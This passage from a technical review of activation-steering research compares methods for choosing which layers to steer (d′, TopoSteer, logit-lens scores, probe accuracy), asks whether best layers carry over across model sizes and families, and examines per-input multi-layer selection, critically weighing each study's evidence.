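The theorem does not establish which order is right. It gives no reason to expect that averaging widely varying differences produces a better steering vector, so the case for TopoSteer depends on the experiments.

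Both papers report success, but they used different comparisons. *Sweep Less, Steer More* compared d′ with a full sweep but not with a random layer. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with random layers and other scores but not with a sweep. They also fixed the steering strength at 1, so a layer could perform poorly because its vector was too weak or too strong at that setting. Neither result shows that its score would succeed under the other paper's conditions.

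The separation column in the table is the closest thing to a test of d′ against chance. Separation did worse than a random layer in three of the five models, and its average over all five was slightly lower. The contrast with the 83 and 97 percent may come from the different behaviours or from tuning the strength. Many layers between 10 and 31 may also steer well once the strength is tuned, in which case the few steered runs contribute more to the result than the score does. A full sweep that included d′, TopoSteer and random layers would settle this, but neither paper includes one.

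### Reading the answer early

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* turns it into a layer score, the share of prompts on which this shortcut already gives the right next token:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{t}\left(\mathbf{U}\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_i)\right)_t = t_i\right]$$

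Here $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_i$ is the state at layer $l$ on prompt $i$, norm is the model's last rescaling step, $\mathbf{U}$ is the matrix that turns a state into one score per token, and $t_i$ is the correct token. For the prompt "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", $t_i$ is "Thursday".

The idea behind the score is that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector added at one layer is still part of the final state. If the output step turns that vector into a high logit for some word, steering should make that word more likely unless later layers interfere. Neither d′ nor LayerNavigator's score has such a link to the output.

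In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the paper compared this choice with an exhaustive search over all layers and with two simpler rules. The figures are the increase in the probability of the target word:

| Task | Exhaustive search | Logit-lens score | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Changing a word (opposites, plurals) | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
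| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The logit-lens score found the best layer or one practically as good on every task, but always taking the second-to-last layer did the same on three of them. The score beat that rule by 0.010 on arithmetic and 0.018 on geography. Its geography result also depends on excluding the last layer, as the figures in the table do. When that layer was a candidate, the score chose it, and steering there had 0.1 percent of the best effect.

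Both the score and the steering effect tend to rise with depth. Their correlation across all layers and tasks in this model was 0.78, but it fell to 0.51 after controlling for layer number. The score therefore helps predict the steering effect beyond what depth alone predicts, but less than the 0.78 correlation suggests. Late layers also have an advantage on tasks with one-word answers, because steering there can almost write the answer directly.

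The same paper uses the score to predict which concepts will respond to steering at all. It tested 23 pairs of opposed answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", in five Pythia models. For each concept, it compared the highest score at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer:

| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation across concepts | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
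| Average steering effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

These correlations are across concepts, not layers, so they don't show that the score picks better layers in larger models. Much of their strength also comes from concepts whose score and effect are both near zero. In Pythia-2.8B, the correlation is 0.86 across all concepts but 0.50 across the ten whose score exceeds 0.05. The paper reports that the number of "steerable" concepts rose from five to nine as the models grew, but it defines a concept as steerable if its score is above 0.1, so the increase shows only that more concepts scored above 0.1.

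Being able to read the answer from the activations does not guarantee a useful steering vector either. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens identified whether the right word was "even" or "odd" on 27 percent of prompts, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. When the output step converted the steering vector into token scores, thousands of other tokens scored higher than "odd".

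The score applies only to behaviours with a known correct token. *Sweep Less, Steer More* points out that sycophancy, hallucination and free text have none, so the method can't be used for most behaviours people want to steer.

### Probe accuracy

Probe accuracy is the oldest of these scores. A researcher trains a probe for the concept at each layer and steers where the probe is most accurate. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks layers this way and steers at the highest-ranked ones. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the steering vector as the classifier instead of training a probe. It steers at every layer where the classifier's F1-score, which is lowered by both false alarms and misses, exceeds 0.7 on the data that produced the vector.

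Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe can fail badly, as the last column of the Gemma table shows. On sequences, steering at that layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, out of a possible 0.350. On arithmetic, the same method came close to the largest possible increase. The probes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing, so their accuracy hardly distinguished good layers from bad.

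*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* explains that when a state has 2,304 numbers, a classifier has so many directions to choose from that it can separate almost any two groups. The data may have added to the problem, since only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to tell these from the rest, always guessing "no" would have been right 98 percent of the time.

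Wang and colleagues compared reading and steering directly in three models that process text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions and, separately, steered towards emotions at each layer. Layers count from 0:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
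| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Before comparing the models, they decided to count reading and steering as following different patterns across layers if their peaks were at least five layers apart or their correlation was below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion and none met the second. Probe accuracy therefore gives some information about where steering works, but not enough to find the best layer.

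The paper's headline claim that steering is about 26 times stronger at the right layers than at the best reading layer is less solid. It compares steering at four layers together, which raised measured joy by 0.549, with steering at layer 27 alone, which raised it by 0.021. When one layer is steered in each case, the ratio is about 7 and the confidence intervals overlap. The MiniCPM result is also weak evidence. When Wang and colleagues steered that model towards joy at four layers, the effect was 0.022, with an interval that included zero, so there may be little steering effect to locate.

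### Why readable information may have no effect

A probe's accuracy at a layer depends only on the states there. The effect of steering also depends on the layers above, which turn the states $\mathbf{H}^l$ into an output $f_l(\mathbf{H}^l)$. Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with strength $c$ at the chosen positions changes the output by

$$f_l(\mathbf{H}^l + c\,\mathbf{v}) - f_l(\mathbf{H}^l)$$

Two models could have identical states at layer $l$ but different layers above it. Probes of those states would be equally accurate in both models, and d′, LayerNavigator's score and TopoSteer's score would also be the same, but steering could work in one model and fail in the other. Of the scores above, only the logit-lens score uses any later part of the model, and it uses only the output step.

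Steering at later layers may come too late to change the answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer where the emotion word first appeared among the 50 most likely tokens. The median was layer 23, three layers after the best layer for steering and four before the best for reading. They suggest that steering works best once the emotion is clearly present but before the choice of word is fixed. A formula based on this idea predicted the best steering layer to within one layer in two of the models but was off by nine in MiniCPM.

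Early layers can hold information in a form that a fixed vector doesn't usefully change. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* trained a small network to correct each state before the output step. On the sequence task, this recovered the right word 91 percent of the time at layer 5, while the plain logit lens recovered none until layer 18. The early states clearly contain what is needed to work out the answer, but the small network may be doing some of that work itself, so the result doesn't show that the model already has the answer at layer 5.

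Even within one layer, the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best for steering it. A good classifier exploits anything that helps it tell the classes apart, including numbers that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the first number in a state contains the concept plus some noise, and the second contains almost the same noise and nothing else. The classes differ only in the first number, so the difference between their averages is $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu} = (1, 0)$. A classifier does better if it subtracts the second number to cancel the noise. With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best direction for reading is

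$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu} \;\propto\; (1,\,-0.9)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes how the numbers vary within a class. Adding this vector to a state would push the second number down almost as much as it pushes the first up, although the second has no connection to the concept.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from the best classifier to the plain difference between the averages, and used each for both reading and steering. A vector can seem effective just because it disturbs the model more, so they adjusted the strengths until every direction changed the predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

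They did this for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for reading was. But for sentiment at the main layer, a direction partway along the series steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the plain difference. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for reading and steering matched.

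Probe accuracy therefore rates each layer by a direction that the researcher usually does not add. d′ avoids this mismatch because it measures separation along the steering vector itself.

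## Does the best layer carry over to models of other sizes and families?

The best layer's number does not carry over from one model to another. Its relative depth carries over better, mainly within a model family, but this only narrows the search to a range of layers. In the results below, "best layer" means the layer where steering changes the behaviour most for steering studies, and the layer that best shows where the model holds or moves information for patching studies.

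### The middle-layer rule

Many researchers skip the search and steer at a fixed fraction of the depth, usually a little below the middle. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how far assistants trust their users, places its single-layer vector at layer 13, about 40 percent of the way up, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It cites earlier work that found abstract information and strong steering effects at such depths. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses a layer one third of the way up, following the work that introduced function vectors.

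Sadeghi and Becker used a layer at about 0.44 of the model's depth and also tested ten depths. Their best classifier worked almost equally well at every tested depth from three eighths upwards, so the choice of layer within that range mattered little for reading a concept. These results give no reason to prefer 0.44 to 0.8 for steering.

The best support for the rule comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 towards and away from refusing harmful requests, one layer at a time. The effect peaked at about 0.4 of the layer count, which is around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, layer 16 of 40 in the 13B model and layer 32 of 80 in the 70B model. Reusing layer 13 in the 70B model would mean steering at 0.16 of its depth, well before the peak.

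The effect itself shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues describe the peak effect $y$ in a model with $x$ billion parameters by

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

which gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three sizes. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through three such points whatever the true relation is, so this is not yet a scaling law. They suspect that the additional layers of a larger model drown out the vector, but they left stronger vectors for later work.

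The rule fails badly on some behaviours. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used vectors that separate memorisation from reasoning and found a median best layer of 3 or 4 in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and 7 in Qwen3-4B (36 layers). However, the worst layer in each sweep lowered accuracy by less than a point on average, so a poor choice usually did little damage.

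### Llama and Mistral against Qwen

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same seven behaviours. The vectors were average differences between contrasting answers, computed separately for each model. Raj searched for the layer in two stages:

1. Steer at every layer with strengths −1 and +1, and find the layer where the two results differ most.
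2. Take the nine layers centred on that one and try four strengths in each direction, up to 2.

The final choice is the layer with the highest sum of $G^{+}$, the largest increase in the behaviour's probability, and $G^{-}$, the largest decrease. For example, a layer with an increase of 0.10 and a decrease of 0.25 scores 0.35, so it is chosen over a layer with an increase of 0.20 and a decrease of 0.10, which scores 0.30.

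In a 32-layer model, the two stages take at most 136 steered runs per behaviour, while trying all eight strengths at every layer would take 256. But a layer that works well only at strength 2 may look weak in the first stage and be excluded from the second.

The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AIs. The table gives the layers the search selected, counted from 0. Raj calculates relative depth by dividing the layer number by the number of the last layer.

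| Model | Most frequent choice | Other choices | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13 (five behaviours) | 12 for sycophancy, 11 for survival instinct | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 (four behaviours) | 16 for sycophancy, 14 for accepting correction, 12 for myopic reward | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 (six behaviours) | 15 for survival instinct | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 (five behaviours) | 19 for survival instinct, 17 for coordination with other AIs | 0.63–0.70 |

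Layer 13 was best in 15 of the 21 cases in the three Llama and Mistral models. These models all have 32 layers and states of the same size, so comparing them can't show whether the layer number or the relative depth carries over. Neither carried over to Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers. The same relative depth would be layer 11 there, but the best layers were 17 to 19. Across all four models, the exact middle of the network was best in only two of the 28 cases.

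The chosen layers worked almost as well on new questions as on the questions used to select them, with average gains of 0.124 and 0.125 across 109 combinations of layer and strength. This confirms that the layers are good, but a neighbouring layer might have done equally well.

In other experiments, good steering layers were also in or above the middle of Qwen models. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B towards long-term options in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 of 36, a relative depth of 0.53 to 0.61, and weakened sharply from layer 23. In the multimodal models that Wang and colleagues steered, the best layers were at relative depths of 0.48 to 0.74.

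The difference between families still depends on the behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which restricts steering vectors to certain directions, reports these best layers:

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |
| Sycophancy | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Refusal | 20 | 10 | 8 |

Qwen's best layer for refusal is much later than the other models', as in Raj's results, but its best layer for toxicity is earlier than theirs. Some of these best layers still work poorly. At layer 20, Qwen's best for refusal, the refusal vector pushed 71 percent of the test inputs in the wrong direction.

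### Strength does not carry over either

A sweep in a new model can miss the best layer if the steering strength is wrong for that model. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steered two Gemma-2 and two Llama-3.1 models at matching relative depths. The Llama models needed strengths of 1 to 4 and often broke down into repetition or empty output at the higher values. The Gemma models needed 25 to 100 and remained stable even at 100. The paper attributes this difference partly to the larger states in Gemma.

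Raj compares strengths through the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of a state at that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{|c|\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}{\text{average length of a state}}$$

Adding a vector of length 2 at strength 3 to states of length 60 gives $\eta = 0.1$. In a model whose states are ten times as long, the same vector would need strength 30 to give the same $\eta$.

Raj fixed $\eta$ at 0.20, steered one behaviour at a time at seven depths in all four models, and measured the effect on the other behaviours. This side effect averaged about 0.036 at relative depth 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Relative depth 0.42 is layer 13 in the 32-layer models, so the layer that most often performed best in the sweep is also at the depth with the largest side effects.

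### Patching profiles as models grow

A patching sweep on a small model can find nothing at a site that matters in a larger one. In the rhyming experiment by Ma and Rui, patching the last word of the first line had no clear effect at any layer in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. At the best layer of each larger Qwen3 model, it redirected this share of completions to the new rhyme:

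| Parameters | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share redirected | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The estimates are rough because each uses only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair. The interval for the 4B model runs from 0.25 to 0.72. The measure counts rhymes instead of recovery, so a model that rarely rhymes would score low wherever the researcher patched it.

Size did not have the same effect in the Llama-3 models. The peak was already 0.66 with 1 billion parameters and 0.91 with 3 billion, then 0.85 with 8 billion and 0.86 with 70 billion.

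A larger model can also use a token position that its smaller relatives do not. Ma and Rui found that patching all layers together at the line break never redirected the rhyme in Gemma-3-12B but did so in 67 percent of completions in Gemma-3-27B. Probe results would have been misleading here, because probes predicted the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the next token in every Gemma-3 model, including the three in which patching the line break had practically no effect.

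The number of layers may matter more than the number of parameters. Kumon and Yanaka patched Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked". The two larger models, which both have 32 layers, processed the link between "who" and the verb earlier than the 16-layer model did. Their patching profiles were similar, although the 6.9B model has larger hidden states. Gemma-3 models with 26 and 48 layers also processed this link earlier than the 16-layer Pythia. The models with more layers therefore processed it at a smaller relative depth, even if "earlier" refers only to layer number.

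Hossain and colleagues found a similar match in their study of outdated names. Their two equally deep Qwen2.5 models shared a peak at layer 23 and a plateau of six layers. The plateau covered 14 layers in Mistral-7B and nine in Llama-3.1-8B. In every model, the profile was nearly flat below a relative depth of about 0.6.

Changing the task can move the peak much further than changing the model. Hossain and colleagues found the peak in Llama-3.1-8B at the last layer. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) used a different task, restoring states from clean prompts in runs on slightly altered ones. The effect peaked at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B, which has the same number of layers. The same study accepted a model's profile only if a control measure called identity recovery reached 80 percent. Qwen2.5-14B passed with 85 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B reached only 67, so its profile could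 not be used as a guide to the larger model's.

In larger models, the effect may also spread over more layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this disturbed later layers. The affected region was broader in Qwen3-14B than in the smaller Qwen3 models. The paper attributes this to depth, since a deeper model can distribute the same work over more layers, but Qwen3-14B has only four more layers than Qwen3-4B.

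*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) likewise found that the effect of swapping states built up most gradually in the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. The other two models tested, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-3B, come from different families, so size may not be the cause.

### Function vectors and task vectors in 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of whether such methods work beyond the models used to develop them. It covers up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. Each model had to perform each task from a prompt without examples, helped only by a vector computed from prompts with examples.

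They tested two kinds of vector. To build a function vector, a researcher patches each attention head's average output into prompts with uninformative examples and ranks the heads by how well this restores the right answer. The vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs, and the researcher adds it to the state at one layer. A task vector is the state at one layer from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the state at the same layer in the prompt without examples.

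Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer. For function vectors they also varied the number of heads, from 2 to 1,024, and the strength, from 0.5 to 64. They divided the accuracy at the best setting by the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations that reached each level:

| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
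|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even with the full search, about a quarter of the combinations stayed below half of the five-example accuracy. Function vectors did especially badly at translating from English into other languages. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond to the intervention at any layer. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so many of the successes depended on choosing the right layer.

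Task vectors worked better in larger models, and reasonably well in all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more, while function vectors showed almost no pattern with size. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, improved function vector results on average and worsened task vector results. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the number of layers, the number of heads, the size of the states and other architectural features, but found none that explained the failures.

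When an intervention fails at every layer, the problem may be the vector rather than the layers. In Mistral-7B, the function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it combined 128 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512. A researcher who built it from the usual ten or so heads would have concluded that no layer works.

The percentages are also too high, because Da Silva and colleagues report the best score among all settings and tested each function vector on only 50 word pairs. At each layer, they tried 64 combinations of head count and strength for function vectors but only one setting for task vectors, so part of the function vectors' lead comes from having more attempts.

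### Reworded questions

Le and Le tested whether steering still works when the wording changes slightly, using five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They altered the test questions in the same three ways as the training examples, and searched for changes that made the steered model less likely to give the target answer but kept the meaning similar.

The share of questions on which this succeeded did not fall with size. For average-difference vectors, averaged over six traits, it was:

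| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 79% | 70% | 88% | 83% |

After the changes, the probability of the target answer was usually around 0.25 or lower. This is weak evidence by itself, because the search stopped as soon as the probability fell below 0.3. Rewording could also have changed the answer of an unsteered model.

A better measure is how often steering still pushed the answer in the intended direction. For conscientiousness, this share fell from 0.97 to 0.52 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.90 to 0.41 in Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it was about 0.5 both before and after, so steering was unreliable from the start. That model is also hard to compare with the others by size, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

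For LayerNavigator, the next table gives the average distance in layers between its choice and the best layer, over three traits and four steering methods, with original and with reworded training examples:

| Model | Number of layers | Original examples | Reworded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 11.9 | 11.5 |

The layer chosen by the score was further from the best layer in the larger models, even before any rewording. With only three models from two families, this may not be an effect of size, but it is a reason not to assume that a score that worked in a small model will work in a large one.

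In the mid-sized and large models, two of the four methods steered better on reworded questions when their vectors came from reworded examples, and results on the original questions mostly stayed the same. But the best layer changed, and LayerNavigator often failed to find the new one, so anyone relying on it would have lost much of the improvement.

Le and Le do not isolate the cause, but a likely one is that LayerNavigator's score does not account for later layers, which help determine whether a vector changes the answer to a reworded question. Near-ties between layers add to the problem. For vectors taken from a trained classifier, the curve of scores barely changed shape after rewording, but in several cases a different layer scored highest.

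### From a small model to a large one

Results from a small model can narrow the range of relative depths to search in a larger one. Raj's Llama and Mistral results cover relative depths of 0.35 to 0.52, or layers 28 to 41 in an 80-layer Llama model. Ali and colleagues' sweep peaked inside that range, at around layer 32 of Llama 2 70B. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 gave better results than at layer 50, although the researchers chose layer 33 after seeing the outputs. Searching 14 layers instead of 80 avoids most of the steered runs, which matters more in deeper models because a full sweep takes more compute.

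Raj's range would have missed all of the best layers in Qwen2.5. Extending it to 0.70 includes them and doubles the search to 28 of 80 layers, but still leaves out the very early layers that worked best for memorisation and reasoning. The range should therefore be based on results for a similar behaviour in the same model family. If the two models also have the same number of layers, the small model's best layer seems a reasonable first candidate. The evidence for this is only two pairs of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and both results come from patching.

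Few published comparisons include models with more than 32 billion parameters. Ali and colleagues swept every layer of a 70B model, but only for refusal. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* steered a model this large at three depths, and Ma and Rui patched one to study rhymes. Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models, including some of this size. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) includes models with up to 72 billion parameters but compares attention heads rather than layers. In every pair of smaller and larger models it compared, the strongest effect of any single head was smaller in the larger model.

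There is even less evidence on trained search. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran DAS across the layers of six models, none with more than about a billion parameters. *MIB* trained DAS at every layer of models with up to 8 billion parameters, but those models come from different families. Kumon and Yanaka patched five models of different sizes, but their main comparison with DAS uses only Pythia-1B. None of these studies tested whether DAS would choose the same relative depth in an 8B model and a 70B model of one family.

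## Should several layers be used, or a different layer for each input?

Steering several layers, or choosing layers separately for each input, can work better than steering one fixed layer. But the largest reported gains come from searches that use the correct answer to each test question to choose the layers. Methods that choose layers without the answer achieve only part of those gains, and almost none in one of the models below. Here, the best layer or set of layers is the one where steering most increases the likelihood of the desired answer.

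### Why the best single layers may not make the best set

A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 sets of three and 201,376 sets of five. Trying every set soon takes too many runs, so the obvious shortcut is to test the layers one at a time and steer the top few. This assumes that the effects of single layers add up. If $e$ is the effect of steering a set of layers, the following difference would have to be close to zero for any two layers $l$ and $m$:

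$$e(\{l, m\}) - e(\{l\}) - e(\{m\})$$

The effect of steering at two layers together often differs from the sum of their separate effects. Steering at layer 12 changes the states at every later layer, so a vector at layer 15 then acts on different states than it did when tested alone. Probabilities also cannot exceed 1, so if an answer starts at a probability of 0.90 and either layer alone raises it by 0.08, the two together cannot raise it by 0.16.

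Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, show that steering more layers, added in order of their average effect, can reduce the effect of steering. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer yes-or-no questions as if it were conscious. Without steering, the answer that matched this trait had an average probability of 81.7 percent. Steering the layer with the largest average effect raised it to 89.2 percent. Adding the second-ranked layer lowered it to 88.7 percent, and adding the third lowered it to 73.6 percent, below the unsteered level.

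Nguyen and colleagues try to account for such interactions by choosing layers in rounds. After adding a vector at the first chosen layer, they run their examples through the steered model and recompute the vectors and scores before choosing the next layer. This takes one pass over the examples per chosen layer, and a later round cannot undo an earlier choice.

### A different layer for each input

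Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, prove with a toy model that the best layer can differ between inputs. The model has four possible inputs, each represented by two numbers at layer 1. Layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero. If the result is $(a, b)$, their score for the desired behaviour simplifies to

$$u(a, b) = 2a - 1 + g(b)$$

where $g$ falls from 0 to −3 as $b$ goes from 0 to 4, stays at −3 until $b$ reaches 12, and then rises by 0.75 per unit. The steering vector, an average difference as usual, is $(1, -6)$ at layer 1 and $(1, 4)$ at layer 2. Both vectors raise the first number, but they move the second in opposite directions.

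For the input $(0, -8)$, steering at layer 1 gives $(1, -14)$. Layer 2 turns the −14 into 0, so lowering the second number did no harm, and the score rises from −1 to 1. Steering at layer 2 instead gives $(1, 4)$ and a score of −2. For the input $(0, 16)$, the better layer is the other one:

| Input | No steering | Steering at layer 1 | Steering at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
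| (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

The best fixed choice is layer 2, with an average score of 2, although it makes the behaviour worse on two of the inputs. Choosing the better layer for each input raises the average to 3.5. The example shows only that such a gain is possible. It also depends on a behaviour score that is not a linear function of the logits, which Gadgil and colleagues consider realistic.

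To see how much the choice matters in practice, they steered two chat models on 13 behaviours with multiple-choice questions. For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference in log probability between the desired and undesired answers. The slope of that line is the question's steerability. For each behaviour, they used the layer with the highest average steerability as the fixed layer.

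Steering each question at its own best layer, rather than at one fixed layer, raised steerability by an average of 55 percent in Llama-2-7B and 86 percent in Qwen-1.5-14B. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Nobody can obtain these gains in practice, because finding a question's best layer means steering at every layer and checking the results against the desired answer. Some gain was also certain in advance, because the best of 32 or 40 scores cannot be lower than the fixed layer's score.

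Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from the question alone. Its input is an embedding, a list of numbers with which a separate model summarises the question's meaning. For each behaviour, they used 40 percent of the 1,000 questions for training and 50 percent for testing:

| Model | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain | Gain with the answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
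| Llama-2-7B | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 55% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 86% |

The predictor achieved roughly a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. A question's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average, though the fourth-best did not, so the predictor can help without finding the best layer. It also worked with some changes to the prompt. When the prompt included an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, the predicted layers still beat the fixed layer by 12 to 47 percent.

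In Qwen3-32B, steering at predicted layers instead of a fixed layer raised steerability from 0.229 to 0.985. But steering at the fixed layer barely worked, moving only 52 percent of questions in the right direction, so it was a weak baseline.

Results on free text also mostly favoured the predictor, but they are harder to trust. The measure sums log probabilities over whole responses, so long responses can dominate it. The paper also reports the same two average truthfulness scores for both smaller models, which looks like a copying error.

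Changing the vector for each input helped more than changing the layer. The method Learn to Steer trains a network to compute a vector for each input, then adds that vector at a fixed layer. Its steerability was 2.098 in Llama and 1.888 in Qwen, higher than with a fixed vector added at predicted layers. Predicting the layer as well raised these scores to 2.363 and 2.071.

### Three layers for each input

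Nelwan and Wicaksono extended this idea to sets of layers. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers, towards six traits and tested each trait on 100 yes-or-no questions. Three of their searches use the right answer, meaning the one that matches the trait:

- Exhaustive search steers all 4,960 sets of three layers on each question and keeps the best.
- Greedy selection steers each of the 32 layers alone on the question and takes the three with the largest effects.
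- Beam search looks for sets of four or five layers. It keeps the four sets with the best average scores and tries adding one more layer only to those.

Greedy selection came close to exhaustive search, even though ranking layers by their average effects had failed. This is probably because the same fixed set is used for questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions whose right answer is "no", and the same kind of vector can push towards either answer, depending on the layer. On one question in Aya whose right answer was "no", steering layers 14 to 16 raised the probability of that answer from 25 to 88 percent, while steering layers 18, 19 and 24 lowered it to 4 percent. Greedy selection measures these effects on the question itself and avoids layers that push the wrong way.

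To choose layers when the right answer is unknown, Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a ranker, a small network that uses an embedding of the question to order the layers. They trained it on the single-layer effects for 200 questions. The next table averages their results over the six traits, with three layers steered at full strength. Gains are in percentage points and cover only questions where the model, before steering, gave the right answer a probability below 99 percent.

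| Choice of three layers | Steered runs needed | Gain, Llama | Gain, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 992,000 in advance | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Trained ranker | 6,400 in advance | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Two fixed sets, picked by predicted answer | 992,000 in advance | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Greedy, answer known | 32 per question | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Exhaustive, answer known | 4,960 per question | 32.5 | 21.7 |

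The paper reports that the ranker recovers, on average across traits, 93 percent of the gain from exhaustive search on Llama and 66 percent on Aya. These figures overstate what the ranker adds, because one fixed set already achieves more than 70 percent of that gain in both models. The ranker obtained about two thirds of the additional gain that exhaustive search finds over the fixed set on Llama, and none of it on Aya. The Aya averages are also uncertain, since only 120 of its 600 questions left room for improvement, and one trait had just eight such questions.

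The two fixed sets in the third row test whether the ranker's advantage comes from guessing the answer. A classifier predicts whether "yes" or "no" matches the trait, and each prediction has its own fixed set of layers. This method did about as well as the ranker on Llama and much better on Aya. When a second series of tests at lower strength is included, the ranker won 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and none of 12 on Aya.

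Finding the two sets took 155 times as many runs as training the ranker. When a smaller search used the same 6,400 runs as the ranker, the two fixed sets still beat it in every comparison on Aya but lost 8 of 12 on Llama. Most of the gain therefore comes from predicting the answer, but a separate ranking for each question can still be useful when runs are limited.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about ordinary use, because the method needs a predicted answer and a request for free text has no such answer to predict. The classifier was right in about 97 percent of test cases, so it could have answered the questions itself without steering.

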